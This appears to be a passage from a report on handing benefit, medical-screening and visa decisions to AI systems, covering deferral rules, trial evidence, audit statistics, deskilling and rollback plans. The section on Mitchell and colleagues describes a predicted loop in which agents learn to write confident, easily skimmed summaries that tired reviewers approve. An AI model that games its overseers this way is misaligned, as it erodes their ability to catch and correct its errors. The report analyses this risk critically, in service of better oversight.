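The rule of three also applies within groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff. After 3,000 claims with no serious errors, the plausible maximum rate of serious errors is 0.1 per cent overall. If only 50 of those claimants had a fluctuating condition, the maximum for them is 6 per cent. Waiting for more such claimants could take years, so the office could run the system on 300 old claims from people with fluctuating conditions. If it made no serious errors, the maximum for this group would fall to about 1 per cent, as long as the old claims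 resemble new ones.

### When the system changes

All of this evidence applies to one version of the system. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that companies release new versions of their large language models, customers rewrite the instructions they give the model, and the documents it draws on change. An office that buys its model from a supplier might not know that something has changed.

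Repeating a trial of 15,000 claims after every update would be impractical. The office could instead run the old and new versions on the same 2,000 past claims and send a panel only the claims they decide differently. If there were 30 such claims, the panel could review them in a few days. The office should replace some of the test claims each year, since a developer who knows them can tune the system to pass. After a major change, such as a new underlying model, the system should return to shadow mode for a while.

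Participants at PHTI's workshop discussed a lighter approach in which a regulator approves a principle, such as safe adjustment of medication, instead of a particular version of a system. A company that had proved its dosing logic once could update the underlying model without a full new application. Patients would get improvements sooner, but the same logic can give different results if a new model interprets their answers differently. The kidney model failed partly because the image format changed, which few people would have classed as a change to its medical reasoning.

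### What regulators ask for

American regulators have authorised many medical AI products without this kind of evidence. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes a study of all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by early December 2025. Only 2.5 per cent, about 34, were linked to registered trials that followed patients forward in time, and researchers had evaluated just three for clinical effectiveness. Regulators may have accepted less evidence because most medical AI still leaves the decision to a clinician. But a company that later wants to remove the clinician cannot treat the authorisation as proof that its system is safe without one.

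Few of the missing trials seem to be planned or under way. *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined 8,532 registered trials of medical AI and found almost none that tested semi-autonomous or generative systems on new patients.

The FDA already lets developers make certain changes without a new submission, and in September 2025 it asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use. PHTI's report suggests matching the evidence to the level of automation. A reviewer might judge an assistive tool by its past advice, while a tool that starts treatment by itself would need monitoring from the outset and explicit safety limits that would tighten if harm increased.

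The American College of Physicians takes a stricter position on Utah's renewals. Writing on its behalf, Carney and Tipton urged the state's Medical Licensing Board to oppose any move to autonomy without "clear, independently validated evidence" that it is safe, effective and equitable. They also asked for appropriate physician oversight, so good evidence would not be enough for them to accept the system working alone.

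## Which cases can be handed to the system first?

If an office's system is good enough to decide only some claims alone, the office can automate just those. The best cases to start with are those where the system makes fewer errors than people and a wrong decision does little harm or is easy to correct. The strongest evidence for dividing work this way comes from breast screening, although radiologists in the main randomised trial there still looked at every image.

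### Deciding some cases and advising on others

In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose that an AI system act alone on a defined group of patients and advise clinicians on others. Written rules, which they call delegation criteria, determine whether the AI decides a case alone, the clinician decides without the AI, or the clinician decides after seeing the AI's prediction.

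Their example is COBIx, a tool that examines tissue samples from the large bowel. About 30 to 40 per cent of these samples are normal, so pathologists spend much of their time confirming that nothing is wrong. COBIx would share the work with them like this:

| Sample | Who reports it |
|---|---|
| The image is blurred, or shows the wrong kind of tissue | Pathologist alone |
| The patient has had a transplant that could cause a rare bowel disease | Pathologist alone |
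| COBIx is unsure | Pathologist, who can ask for the prediction |
| COBIx is confident that the sample is abnormal | Pathologist, with the prediction |
| COBIx is confident that the sample is normal, but the bowel looked abnormal on camera | Pathologist |
| COBIx is confident that the sample is normal, and the bowel looked normal on camera | COBIx alone |

In the last row, COBIx can act alone only if the tissue findings match what the doctor saw inside the bowel. The confidence score reflects only the tissue. COBIx has never learned to recognise the rare transplant disease, so it could misdiagnose it with a high confidence score.

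Jia and colleagues therefore think the criteria should include more than a confidence score. They add the type of task, the patient's history, how serious a mistake would be, and the known weaknesses of the AI and the people. The benefit office would need similar rules. Its system might give a very high confidence score to refusing the woman with the back injury, because apart from the letter on page 41, her claim looks like hundreds that the office refused. A rule that sends every claim involving a fluctuating condition to a caseworker would protect her whatever the score.

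The COBIx workflow is a proposal, and its designers report no trial of it. They expect it to suit image reading better than intensive care, where a patient's condition can change quickly.

### How a threshold divides the cases

The simplest deferral rule uses only the system's confidence score for each case. The office chooses a threshold, and the system decides the cases that score at or above it and passes the rest to a person. The share of cases the system decides is called its coverage. Lowering the threshold increases coverage, but the added cases have lower confidence scores.

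Suppose caseworkers working alone make 300 errors in 10,000 claims, with 100 errors on the 6,000 easiest claims and 200 on the 4,000 hard ones. The system then takes over the easy claims and gets 0.5 per cent of them wrong, which is 30 errors. The caseworkers keep the hard claims and still get 5 per cent of them wrong, which is 200 errors. The total falls from 300 to 230, entirely because there are fewer errors on the easy claims.

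The office could find this threshold by sorting old claims by score and handing the system 2,000 more at a time:

| Claims the system decides | System's errors | Caseworkers' errors on the rest | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 270 | 272 |
| 4,000 | 10 | 240 | 250 |
| 6,000 | 30 | 200 | 230 |
| 8,000 | 110 | 130 | 240 |
| 10,000 | 510 | 0 | 510 |

The system would make far more errors than the caseworkers if it decided every claim, but dividing the claims between them can lead to fewer errors than either would make alone. Total errors are lowest when the system decides 6,000 claims. On the next 2,000, the system would make 80 errors and the caseworkers 70, so handing those over would add ten errors. The office might still hand them over to halve the number of claims left for caseworkers.

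Some thresholds are set to meet a workload target instead. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review, lists a simulation in which researchers chose a threshold in advance to spare radiologists about half of the examinations. This fixes how much work the system saves, but the researchers then have to measure how many cancers it misses.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The calculation assumes that the system's scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that it is right in 90 per cent of the cases to which it gives a score of 0.9. Jia and colleagues warn that neural networks tend to be overconfident. If the benefit office's system were wrong on 2 per cent of the 6,000 easy claims instead of 0.5 per cent, it would make 120 errors on them. The total would then be 320, which is more than with no system. The system reduces total errors only if its error rate on the easy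 claims stays below about 1.7 per cent.

The same score can also mean something different when a system moves from old data to live cases. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes tests of Google's mammography system in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers first used 115,973 past mammograms, then ran the system on 9,266 live cases at 12 sites without affecting anyone's care. The live cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the system's threshold needed recalibrating.

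A software update can cause a similar problem even if it makes the system better. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, the newer version of a mammography model gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, while the older version gave it to 87.1 per cent. A clinic that installed the update but kept its old threshold would divide its images differently without having decided to. The newer version was no better at spotting interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. Each version gave its highest score to only about 45 per cent of those.

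The caseworkers may also do worse once all their claims are hard. If fatigue raised their error rate on the 4,000 hard claims from 5 to 7 per cent, they would make 280 errors, and the total would be 310 even with a perfectly calibrated system. But they might miss fewer mistakes and false statements, because these would be more common in the remaining claims, and people searching images miss fewer targets when the targets are common. They might also have more time for each claim, if the office did not cut too many jobs.

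An office might well cut too many staff, because easy cases take less time. Suppose an easy claim takes two minutes and a hard one takes 12. The 10,000 claims then take 1,000 hours, and the 6,000 easy ones take only 200 of those. Automating 60 per cent of the claims would save 20 per cent of the work. If a manager cut staff by 60 per cent, those left would have 400 hours to do 800 hours of work. Jia and colleagues give the same warning about pathologists and radiologists.

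They also worry about training. Clinicians usually start with simple cases, and a trainee who rarely sees a normal sample may misjudge what normal looks like, or how common it is, and diagnose disease too often. The office could reduce this risk by leaving some easy claims to its trainees.

### Learning when to defer

A confidence threshold sends a case to a person when the system's confidence is low, but the person isn't necessarily better at those cases. Learned deferral uses a model trained to predict whether the person or the system is more likely to be right.

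*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) describes the best-known example, CoDoC, which was developed mainly at Google and DeepMind. CoDoC is a second, much simpler model added to a diagnostic AI. It needs only three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinician's decision, and whether the patient turned out to have the disease. A hospital can therefore use it with a commercial product without access to the product's inner workings.

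From these facts, CoDoC estimates how well the AI and clinicians perform at each score. If the AI is right on 80 of 100 past cases with scores around 0.4 and clinicians are right on 88, CoDoC defers new cases with that score to a clinician. The office made the same comparison for its fourth group of 2,000 claims. A separate setting determines how much weight CoDoC gives to finding disease compared with avoiding false alarms.

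When a dataset has only a few dozen cancers to learn from, many different thresholds for handing over cases can fit the past cases equally well, and some will do badly on new ones. CoDoC smooths its estimates by drawing on cases with similar scores. On one American dataset, with only 26 cancers to learn from, it did better than a method that searched for thresholds directly.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women. Two radiologists normally read each British mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC let the AI decide some cases and sent the others through this process. With CoDoC, 41 per 1,000 women would have been called back for more tests instead of 48, with the same number of cancers found. The average number of human readings per case would have fallen from 2.1 to 0.7.

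CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, although their ages were not among its inputs. The AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists in this group.

CoDoC was less successful with tuberculosis. The researchers tested it with five commercial AI systems on chest X-rays from screening centres in Bangladesh, where all five systems did better than the radiologists. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of the systems but did not improve the other two. To see whether a better rule could have helped, the researchers trained CoDoC on the test cases themselves and let it defer in up to ten separate score ranges. Even with this advantage, it barely improved on the two systems alone. The radiologists were right in some cases where those systems were wrong, but the scores did not show which ones.

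An organisation can run the same test before it builds a deferral rule. If no rule based on the scores helps, the organisation needs other information to decide which cases people should see, or it may not need people to make these decisions at all.

All of these results come from simulations with old cases. The radiologists had read the easy images along with the hard ones, so the tests could not show whether radiologists would tire if only the hard ones were left. CoDoC lets the AI decide whenever it seems likely to be more accurate, but Jia and colleagues think people should see some serious cases even then.

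Other researchers have tried to pass fewer cases to experts. In *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) gave their method an estimate of how uncertain each diagnosis was. For fluid around the lungs, it passed 36 per cent of patients to experts, while a method without this estimate passed 69 per cent. The two methods were equally accurate on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms.

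*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies an approach like CoDoC's to scarring of the liver. The AI was better at recognising early scarring, while radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. Dividing the patients between them reduced the need for a radiologist by 74 to 92 per cent. Deferral should work well in cases like this, where the AI and the radiologists each have a clear strength.

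The AI can instead settle the doubtful cases. *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* tested this on past images, along with a version that combined the AI's and the radiologist's decisions in uncertain cases. The combined version had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.83 for unaided radiologists. But it is harder to tell when a system is wrong about doubtful cases, so they are a poor choice to hand over first.

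### Breast screening with fewer human readings

The Swedish MASAI trial tested a cautious version of this approach on more than 100,000 women between 2021 and 2022. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

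The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44 per cent fewer than the standard group's 109,692. That is about 1.2 readings per woman instead of 2.1.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results, which cover the two years after screening. Interval cancers are the most important measure because they include cancers that the readers missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. ecancer reports the counts as 82 and 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

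The trial had a non-inferiority design, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an interval cancer rate up to 20 per cent higher than with standard screening. The results were compatible with anything from a 35 per cent lower rate to an 18 per cent higher one, so the AI met that limit narrowly. An 18 per cent higher rate would mean about three more women in every 10,000 having an interval cancer.

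Screening found 80.5 per cent of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8 per cent in the standard group. In both groups, 98.5 per cent of healthy women got a clear result.

These results are good evidence for replacing the second radiologist but weaker evidence for replacing the first, because a radiologist still looked at every image, including those the AI classified as safe. The radiologists also saw the AI's marks, so the trial cannot separate the effect of those marks from the effect of assigning the readings differently.

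Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study that went further. The study, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, covered 31,301 women screened between 2022 and 2024. Under the AI strategy, images that the system rated low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read each of the others with the AI's help. Radiologists read only about a third of the examinations, and their workload fell by 63.6 per cent.

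For every 1,000 women, the strategy found 7.3 cancers, compared with 6.3 under standard double reading, and called back 55 women, compared with 48. Both increases came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds up a three-dimensional image of the breast, both rates stayed about the same.

The AI could help radiologists find more cancers in the images they read while missing a few in the images they don't, so a higher detection rate does not show that it was safe to leave those images unread. Researchers have to follow the women with clear results, as the MASAI team did, to learn how many later develop an interval cancer.

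*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which researchers applied an AI system to 30,724 past tomosynthesis examinations. If radiologists had read only the examinations it rated high-risk, they would have read about 70 per cent fewer images and missed 2.7 per cent of the cancers that screening had found. A health service could use the time saved to screen more women, which might find more cancers than it missed, but that would not help a woman whose cancer was on an unread image.

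Norway's current trial takes the more cautious approach. According to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *AIMS Norway*, one or two radiologists will read each mammogram in the AI group, depending on the AI's assessment of risk.

### Autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease

In diabetic eye screening, a device already makes a diagnosis by itself. Diabetes can damage the retina long before a person notices any sight loss. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a system that looks for this damage. Its developer had tested it on patients in primary care clinics and compared its results with those of expert graders. The system met the accuracy targets its developer had set beforehand.

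A clinic staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software gives a result without a doctor looking at the pictures. The result is advice either to see an eye specialist or to come back for another test in a year. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result.

The device's task is narrow. It is for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with this eye disease, and it does not choose a treatment or look for other conditions such as glaucoma. A false alarm leads to an appointment with a specialist, who can correct it. A missed case is more serious because the patient may not be checked again for a year, although the disease usually develops slowly.

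The developer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said that it accepts liability for the device's diagnoses. This makes sense, because the staff who take the photographs are not trained to read them and could not catch a mistake. Jia and colleagues also argue that letting an AI act alone could stop clinicians from taking the blame for errors they had no real chance to notice. But they add that the blame might then fall on clinicians the company employs to audit its results.

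The developer's promise covers only the diagnosis. If the device correctly refers a patient but the clinic never books the appointment, the patient can still go blind.

### Automating only the favourable answer

An office can also let its system approve applications but not reject them. The benefit office's system might approve straightforward claims overnight and send all the others to a caseworker. Nobody would lose an income because of software alone, and most claimants would get their money sooner.

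For some visitor visa applications, Canada's immigration department uses software that can approve the most straightforward applicants as eligible. An officer still checks whether there is another reason to keep them out, such as a criminal record, and only an officer can refuse an application.

Critics object that officers may become suspicious of everyone the software did not approve. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applicants should be refused, and the software approves 6,000 people, including 60 who should be refused. The other 4,000 include 940 who should be refused, or nearly one in four, compared with one in ten among all applicants. This gives officers some reason to be more suspicious, but 3,060 of the 4,000 still deserve a visa.

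If officers used to wrongly refuse 3 per cent of deserving applicants, they made 270 such mistakes in 10,000 applications. If they now wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the 3,060, they make 306, which is more than before even though the software refused nobody.

The department could hide from officers whether the software had considered an application, but they would soon notice that the easy ones had gone. Returning one in ten of the software's approvals to the officers' pile would help with training and with checking the software. It would do little about the suspicion, because about one in five applications in the pile would still deserve refusal. The department would probably do better to require a specific reason for every refusal and to watch whether officers start refusing similar applicants more often than they used to.

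The software may also approve some groups less often than others, especially if it was trained on officers' past decisions. Applicants in those groups would then wait longer and face more suspicion, as people do when a ranking tool sorts them wrongly.

Favourable decisions can also harm the people who receive them. A wrongly approved visa mostly affects the country that issued it, but a wrong all-clear on a mammogram harms the patient. A benefit paid by mistake can hurt the claimant if the office demands the money back years later. Before automating approvals, the benefit office could promise not to recover money that its system paid in error to claimants who had told the truth.

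## What oversight is needed after the system decides alone?

Once a benefit office lets its system decide claims alone, nobody reads a refusal before it goes out. The office has to find mistakes afterwards by checking a sample of decisions, tracking what happens to claimants and reviewing complaints. It also needs a rule for taking decisions back from the system, and staff who can still make them.

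### What a monthly audit can detect

Suppose the system decides 1,000 claims a month and an auditor checks 100 of them, chosen at random. That is 10 per cent, the minimum in the last phase of Utah's acne pilot. If the system is wrong on 1 per cent of claims, she will find an average of one mistake a month. If a software update raises the error rate to 3 per cent, she will find an average of three.

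The monthly count varies by chance, so the office has to choose how many mistakes should trigger an alarm. If it chooses four, it will get a false alarm in about 2 per cent of normal months, or once every four or five years. But the alarm will sound in only about 35 per cent of bad months, so the office will take nearly three months on average to notice the change. By then the system will have made about 85 wrong decisions, and the auditor will have seen eight or nine of them.

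A lower alarm or a larger sample speeds this up:

| Claims checked per month | Mistakes that trigger the alarm | Normal months with a false alarm | Bad months caught | Average months to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 8% | 58% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 4 | 2% | 35% | 2.8 |
| 200 | 6 | 2% | 56% | 1.8 |
| 300 | 8 | 1% | 68% | 1.5 |

Checking 300 claims a month instead of 100 takes another 67 hours, at 20 minutes per claim. Lowering the alarm threshold to three adds no work at first, but the office would have to investigate a false alarm about once a year.

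The office can also pool results over several months without checking any more claims. If it adds up three months of checks and sets the alarm at seven mistakes, it will get a false alarm in about 3 per cent of normal quarters and catch about 80 per cent of bad ones. With a separate alarm each month set at four mistakes, it would get a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal quarters and catch 73 per cent of bad ones. But the pooled result arrives only at the end of the quarter, while a monthly alarm might sound after a few weeks.

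Pooling months is more useful for small changes. If the error rate rises from 1 to 2 per cent, the monthly alarm would detect the rise in only 14 per cent of months. Over a year, it would sound at least once 84 per cent of the time, but it would also sound in about 20 per cent of normal years, when the rate stays at 1 per cent. An alarm set at 20 mistakes a year would detect the rise about as often (82 per cent of the time) and sound falsely in only 2 per cent of normal years. The office could use the monthly alarm for sudden faults and the yearly total for slow decline.

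These figures assume that the auditor spots every mistake in her sample. If she caught only half, as reviewers in several experiments did, a 3 per cent error rate would look like 1.5 per cent. The monthly alarm, which is set at four detected mistakes, would then go off in about 6 per cent of the months when the true rate was 3 per cent, and the office would take more than a year on average to notice the problem. She should therefore decide each claim from the original file before she sees the system's answer.

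### Looking where mistakes are likely

A random audit finds few of the mistakes that affect small groups, so the office should also check some claims that look risky. These might include claims from people with fluctuating conditions, claims that the system decided but nearly deferred to a person, and the first claims decided after an update.

In the earlier example, the system is wrong on 12 per cent of the 100 claims involving a fluctuating condition and 2 per cent of the other 900, or 3 per cent overall. A random sample of 100 claims would contain about ten from the first group, with about one mistake among them. An auditor who instead checked 50 claims from each group would find about six mistakes in the first and one in the second.

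She has to weight each group by its real size when she calculates the system's error rate, which gives 3 per cent. Adding up the errors without weighting would give 7 per cent, which is too high because she over-sampled the difficult group. If she picks risky claims by instinct instead of a fixed method, she can't make this correction, so she should leave those results out of the error rate.

### Outcomes and warning signs

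Some signs of trouble don't require anyone to judge a claim. If the system normally refuses 200 of 1,000 claims a month, chance alone will usually keep the count between about 175 and 225, so a month with 260 refusals would stand out. But 20 extra wrong refusals would raise the count only to 220, which is within the normal range. The refusal count can therefore reveal a large fault quickly, but it would probably miss the change in the audit example.

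Later outcomes, such as how many refused claimants reapply and succeed or how many patients go to hospital after a prescription renewal, are closer to what matters. They can take a long time to appear, and the Swedish breast-screening trial needed two years of follow-up. They are also missing for some cases, such as the applicants whom the lender refused.

### Why appeals undercount mistakes

At a 3 per cent error rate, the system makes 30 wrong decisions a month. If half of them are wrong approvals, almost nobody will appeal against those 15.

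Many of the 15 people it wrongly refused may not appeal either. The woman with the back injury might assume that a caseworker read her consultant's letter and found it unconvincing. If she knew no person had opened the file, she would have more reason to object. Others may be too ill to fill in the form, unable to get advice, or afraid of losing another benefit. Some do not see the decision in time, as happened to one claimant in Michigan. If three of the 15 appeal, the office learns of about a tenth of the month's mistakes.

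The number of appeals can also change when the error rate doesn't. It might fall because the system has improved, or because the office has shortened the deadline for appeals. The office could learn more by phoning 20 randomly chosen refused claimants each month and asking whether the letter left out anything important. Every refusal letter should say that a system made the decision and list the documents it used, so that the woman can see that her consultant's letter is missing.

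Appeals are still valuable because they can expose a kind of mistake the auditor hasn't thought of. Software tends to repeat its mistakes, so when a claimant wins an appeal, the office should also search for other claims with the same problem.

### Do people lose skills they stop using?

Caseworkers can take decisions back from the system only if they still know how to make them. The best-known evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. The AI then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided work before and after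 it was introduced.

In the three months before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided colonoscopies, or 28.4 per cent. In the three months after, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unaided colonoscopies, or 22.4 per cent. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Rogelberg (2025) reports that the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, who suspected that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause.

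The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Sánchez mentions the season, the mix of patients and trends over time. Poland also suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found a fall, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually good period ends.

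Lost skill may not be the whole explanation. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies, which is also below the earlier unaided rate, although that difference could be due to chance. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

A Norwegian trial found no clear loss. For Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

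| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. However, the results for the experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent, which would be almost as large as the loss in Poland. The experienced doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, and people who barely rely on a tool have less to lose when it is removed.

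Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest that both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss of skill may fade after people stop using AI. Even then, an office that suddenly took its decisions back would need its staff at their best in the first weeks. The Polish doctors also still performed about half of their colonoscopies without AI. Caseworkers who had decided no claims for two years might have lost more skill, and neither study tested anyone in that position.

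### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, reasons and actions faster than a person can read them and keeps asking her to approve the next step, so she begins to approve without reading closely. Because she does less of the work herself, she also gradually loses the skill to judge it. Developers may then treat her approvals as signs of success when they train the next version, which could learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that she approves even faster.

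Good evidence supports the first step, since people lose concentration and come to rely on systems that are usually right. The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is thinner. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish study but not the Norwegian trial, which appeared two months before their paper.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed the introduction of AI for planning radiation treatment at a North American hospital group for a year. Planning became 15 per cent faster, but one cancer specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted approving plans too quickly. The 42 participants took part in interviews and workshops and talked through their work aloud. These methods can show what specialists notice about themselves, but they can't establish how much worse their unaided plans became.

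Another of their sources is an experiment in which 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or unaided while researchers recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connections between brain regions and had the most trouble quoting their own essays. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that a study of this kind needs about 159 participants. Only 18 of the 54 completed the final session, in which people switched between ChatGPT and writing unaided. Weaker connections don't necessarily mean less thinking. The search-engine group could also quote their essays about as well as the unaided group. Writing an essay in a laboratory is also quite different from checking an agent every day.

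Mitchell and colleagues also draw on Gerlich's study of 666 people. According to *PAUSE* (2026), participants who used AI tools more tended to score lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. This is a correlation, so people who think less critically may be more inclined to use AI.

Mitchell and colleagues repeatedly cite interviews with software developers by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who documented the shortcuts people take with agents but didn't measure whether people's ability declined. The training loop, in which agents learn to exploit tired reviewers, is a prediction that draws on research showing that people prefer AI models that flatter them. Mitchell and colleagues give no example of an agent that has learned to do this.

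Mitchell and colleagues anticipate the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. This is a good reason to think overseeing agents is hard, but it doesn't show that the work damages people's abilities. For that claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely on the brain study and on people's own accounts.

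The paper's remedies would be worthwhile even if the damage turned out to be small. It recommends that people regularly do the task without AI, rotate between duties and take enforced breaks. It also recommends planting known errors in an agent's work and giving reviewers who miss them a rest or more training. Auditors would re-examine past decisions and compare the agent's summary of its work with the raw log. The paper doesn't test these measures, and it warns that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance that employers could misuse.

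### Going back to an earlier stage

Before launch, while nobody has an interest in dismissing warning signs, the office should write a rule for taking decisions back from the system. The rule should name the official who can do this and the events that require her to do it. In Utah's acne pilot, one severe injury to a patient is enough to require it.

An audit alarm is less certain, so the office might first check another 200 claims and go back if it finds five or more mistakes. It would find that many about 72 per cent of the time if the error rate were 3 per cent, and 5 per cent of the time at the normal rate. Until the result is in, a caseworker should read every refusal before it goes out.

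Caseworkers who take over decisions from a faulty system should not see its recommendations. If the system were returned to decision support, its recommendations would have the same faults, and caseworkers would accept many of the wrong ones.

Returning to manual decisions also takes staff. At 20 minutes each, deciding 1,000 claims a month takes 333 hours, or about three caseworkers with 110 hours each. If the office had kept only the 33 hours it needs for auditing, it could decide 100 claims a month by hand, and the other 900 would join a queue. After four months of hiring and training, 3,600 claims would be waiting. Even with four caseworkers, the office would need another 11 months to clear them. Officials who know this will be very reluctant to switch the system off.

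A partial return, in which caseworkers judge only the claims the system refuses, takes much less staff time. If the system refuses 200 claims a month, a caseworker can judge them all in 67 hours, and one full-time person could do this and the monthly audit. Some wrong approvals would continue, but a person would read the file before anyone lost an income. For a full return, the office would need staff it could call back from other jobs, or an agreement to borrow staff from another office.

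Those people need practice. If four of them share the monthly audit and judge the files without seeing the system's answers, each will decide 25 claims a month unaided. It is unclear whether that is enough to maintain their skills, but the office could get some idea by planting errors.

The manual process also has to work, and the office could test it by deciding one day's claims entirely by hand every few months. It might discover that staff can no longer open the original documents without the system, or that nobody still has the legal authority to sign a refusal. The supplier's contract should guarantee access to the documents when the system is off.

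The office also has to correct the wrong decisions the system has already made. In the audit example, about 76 wrong decisions would still stand when the alarm sounded, because the auditor had never seen them. Rechecking every claim since the fault began would take more than 900 hours, but if the office knows the cause, it can recheck far fewer. For example, if an update made the system ignore everything after page 40, the office could pull only the files longer than that, correct the mistakes and pay the affected claimants without waiting for them to appeal.
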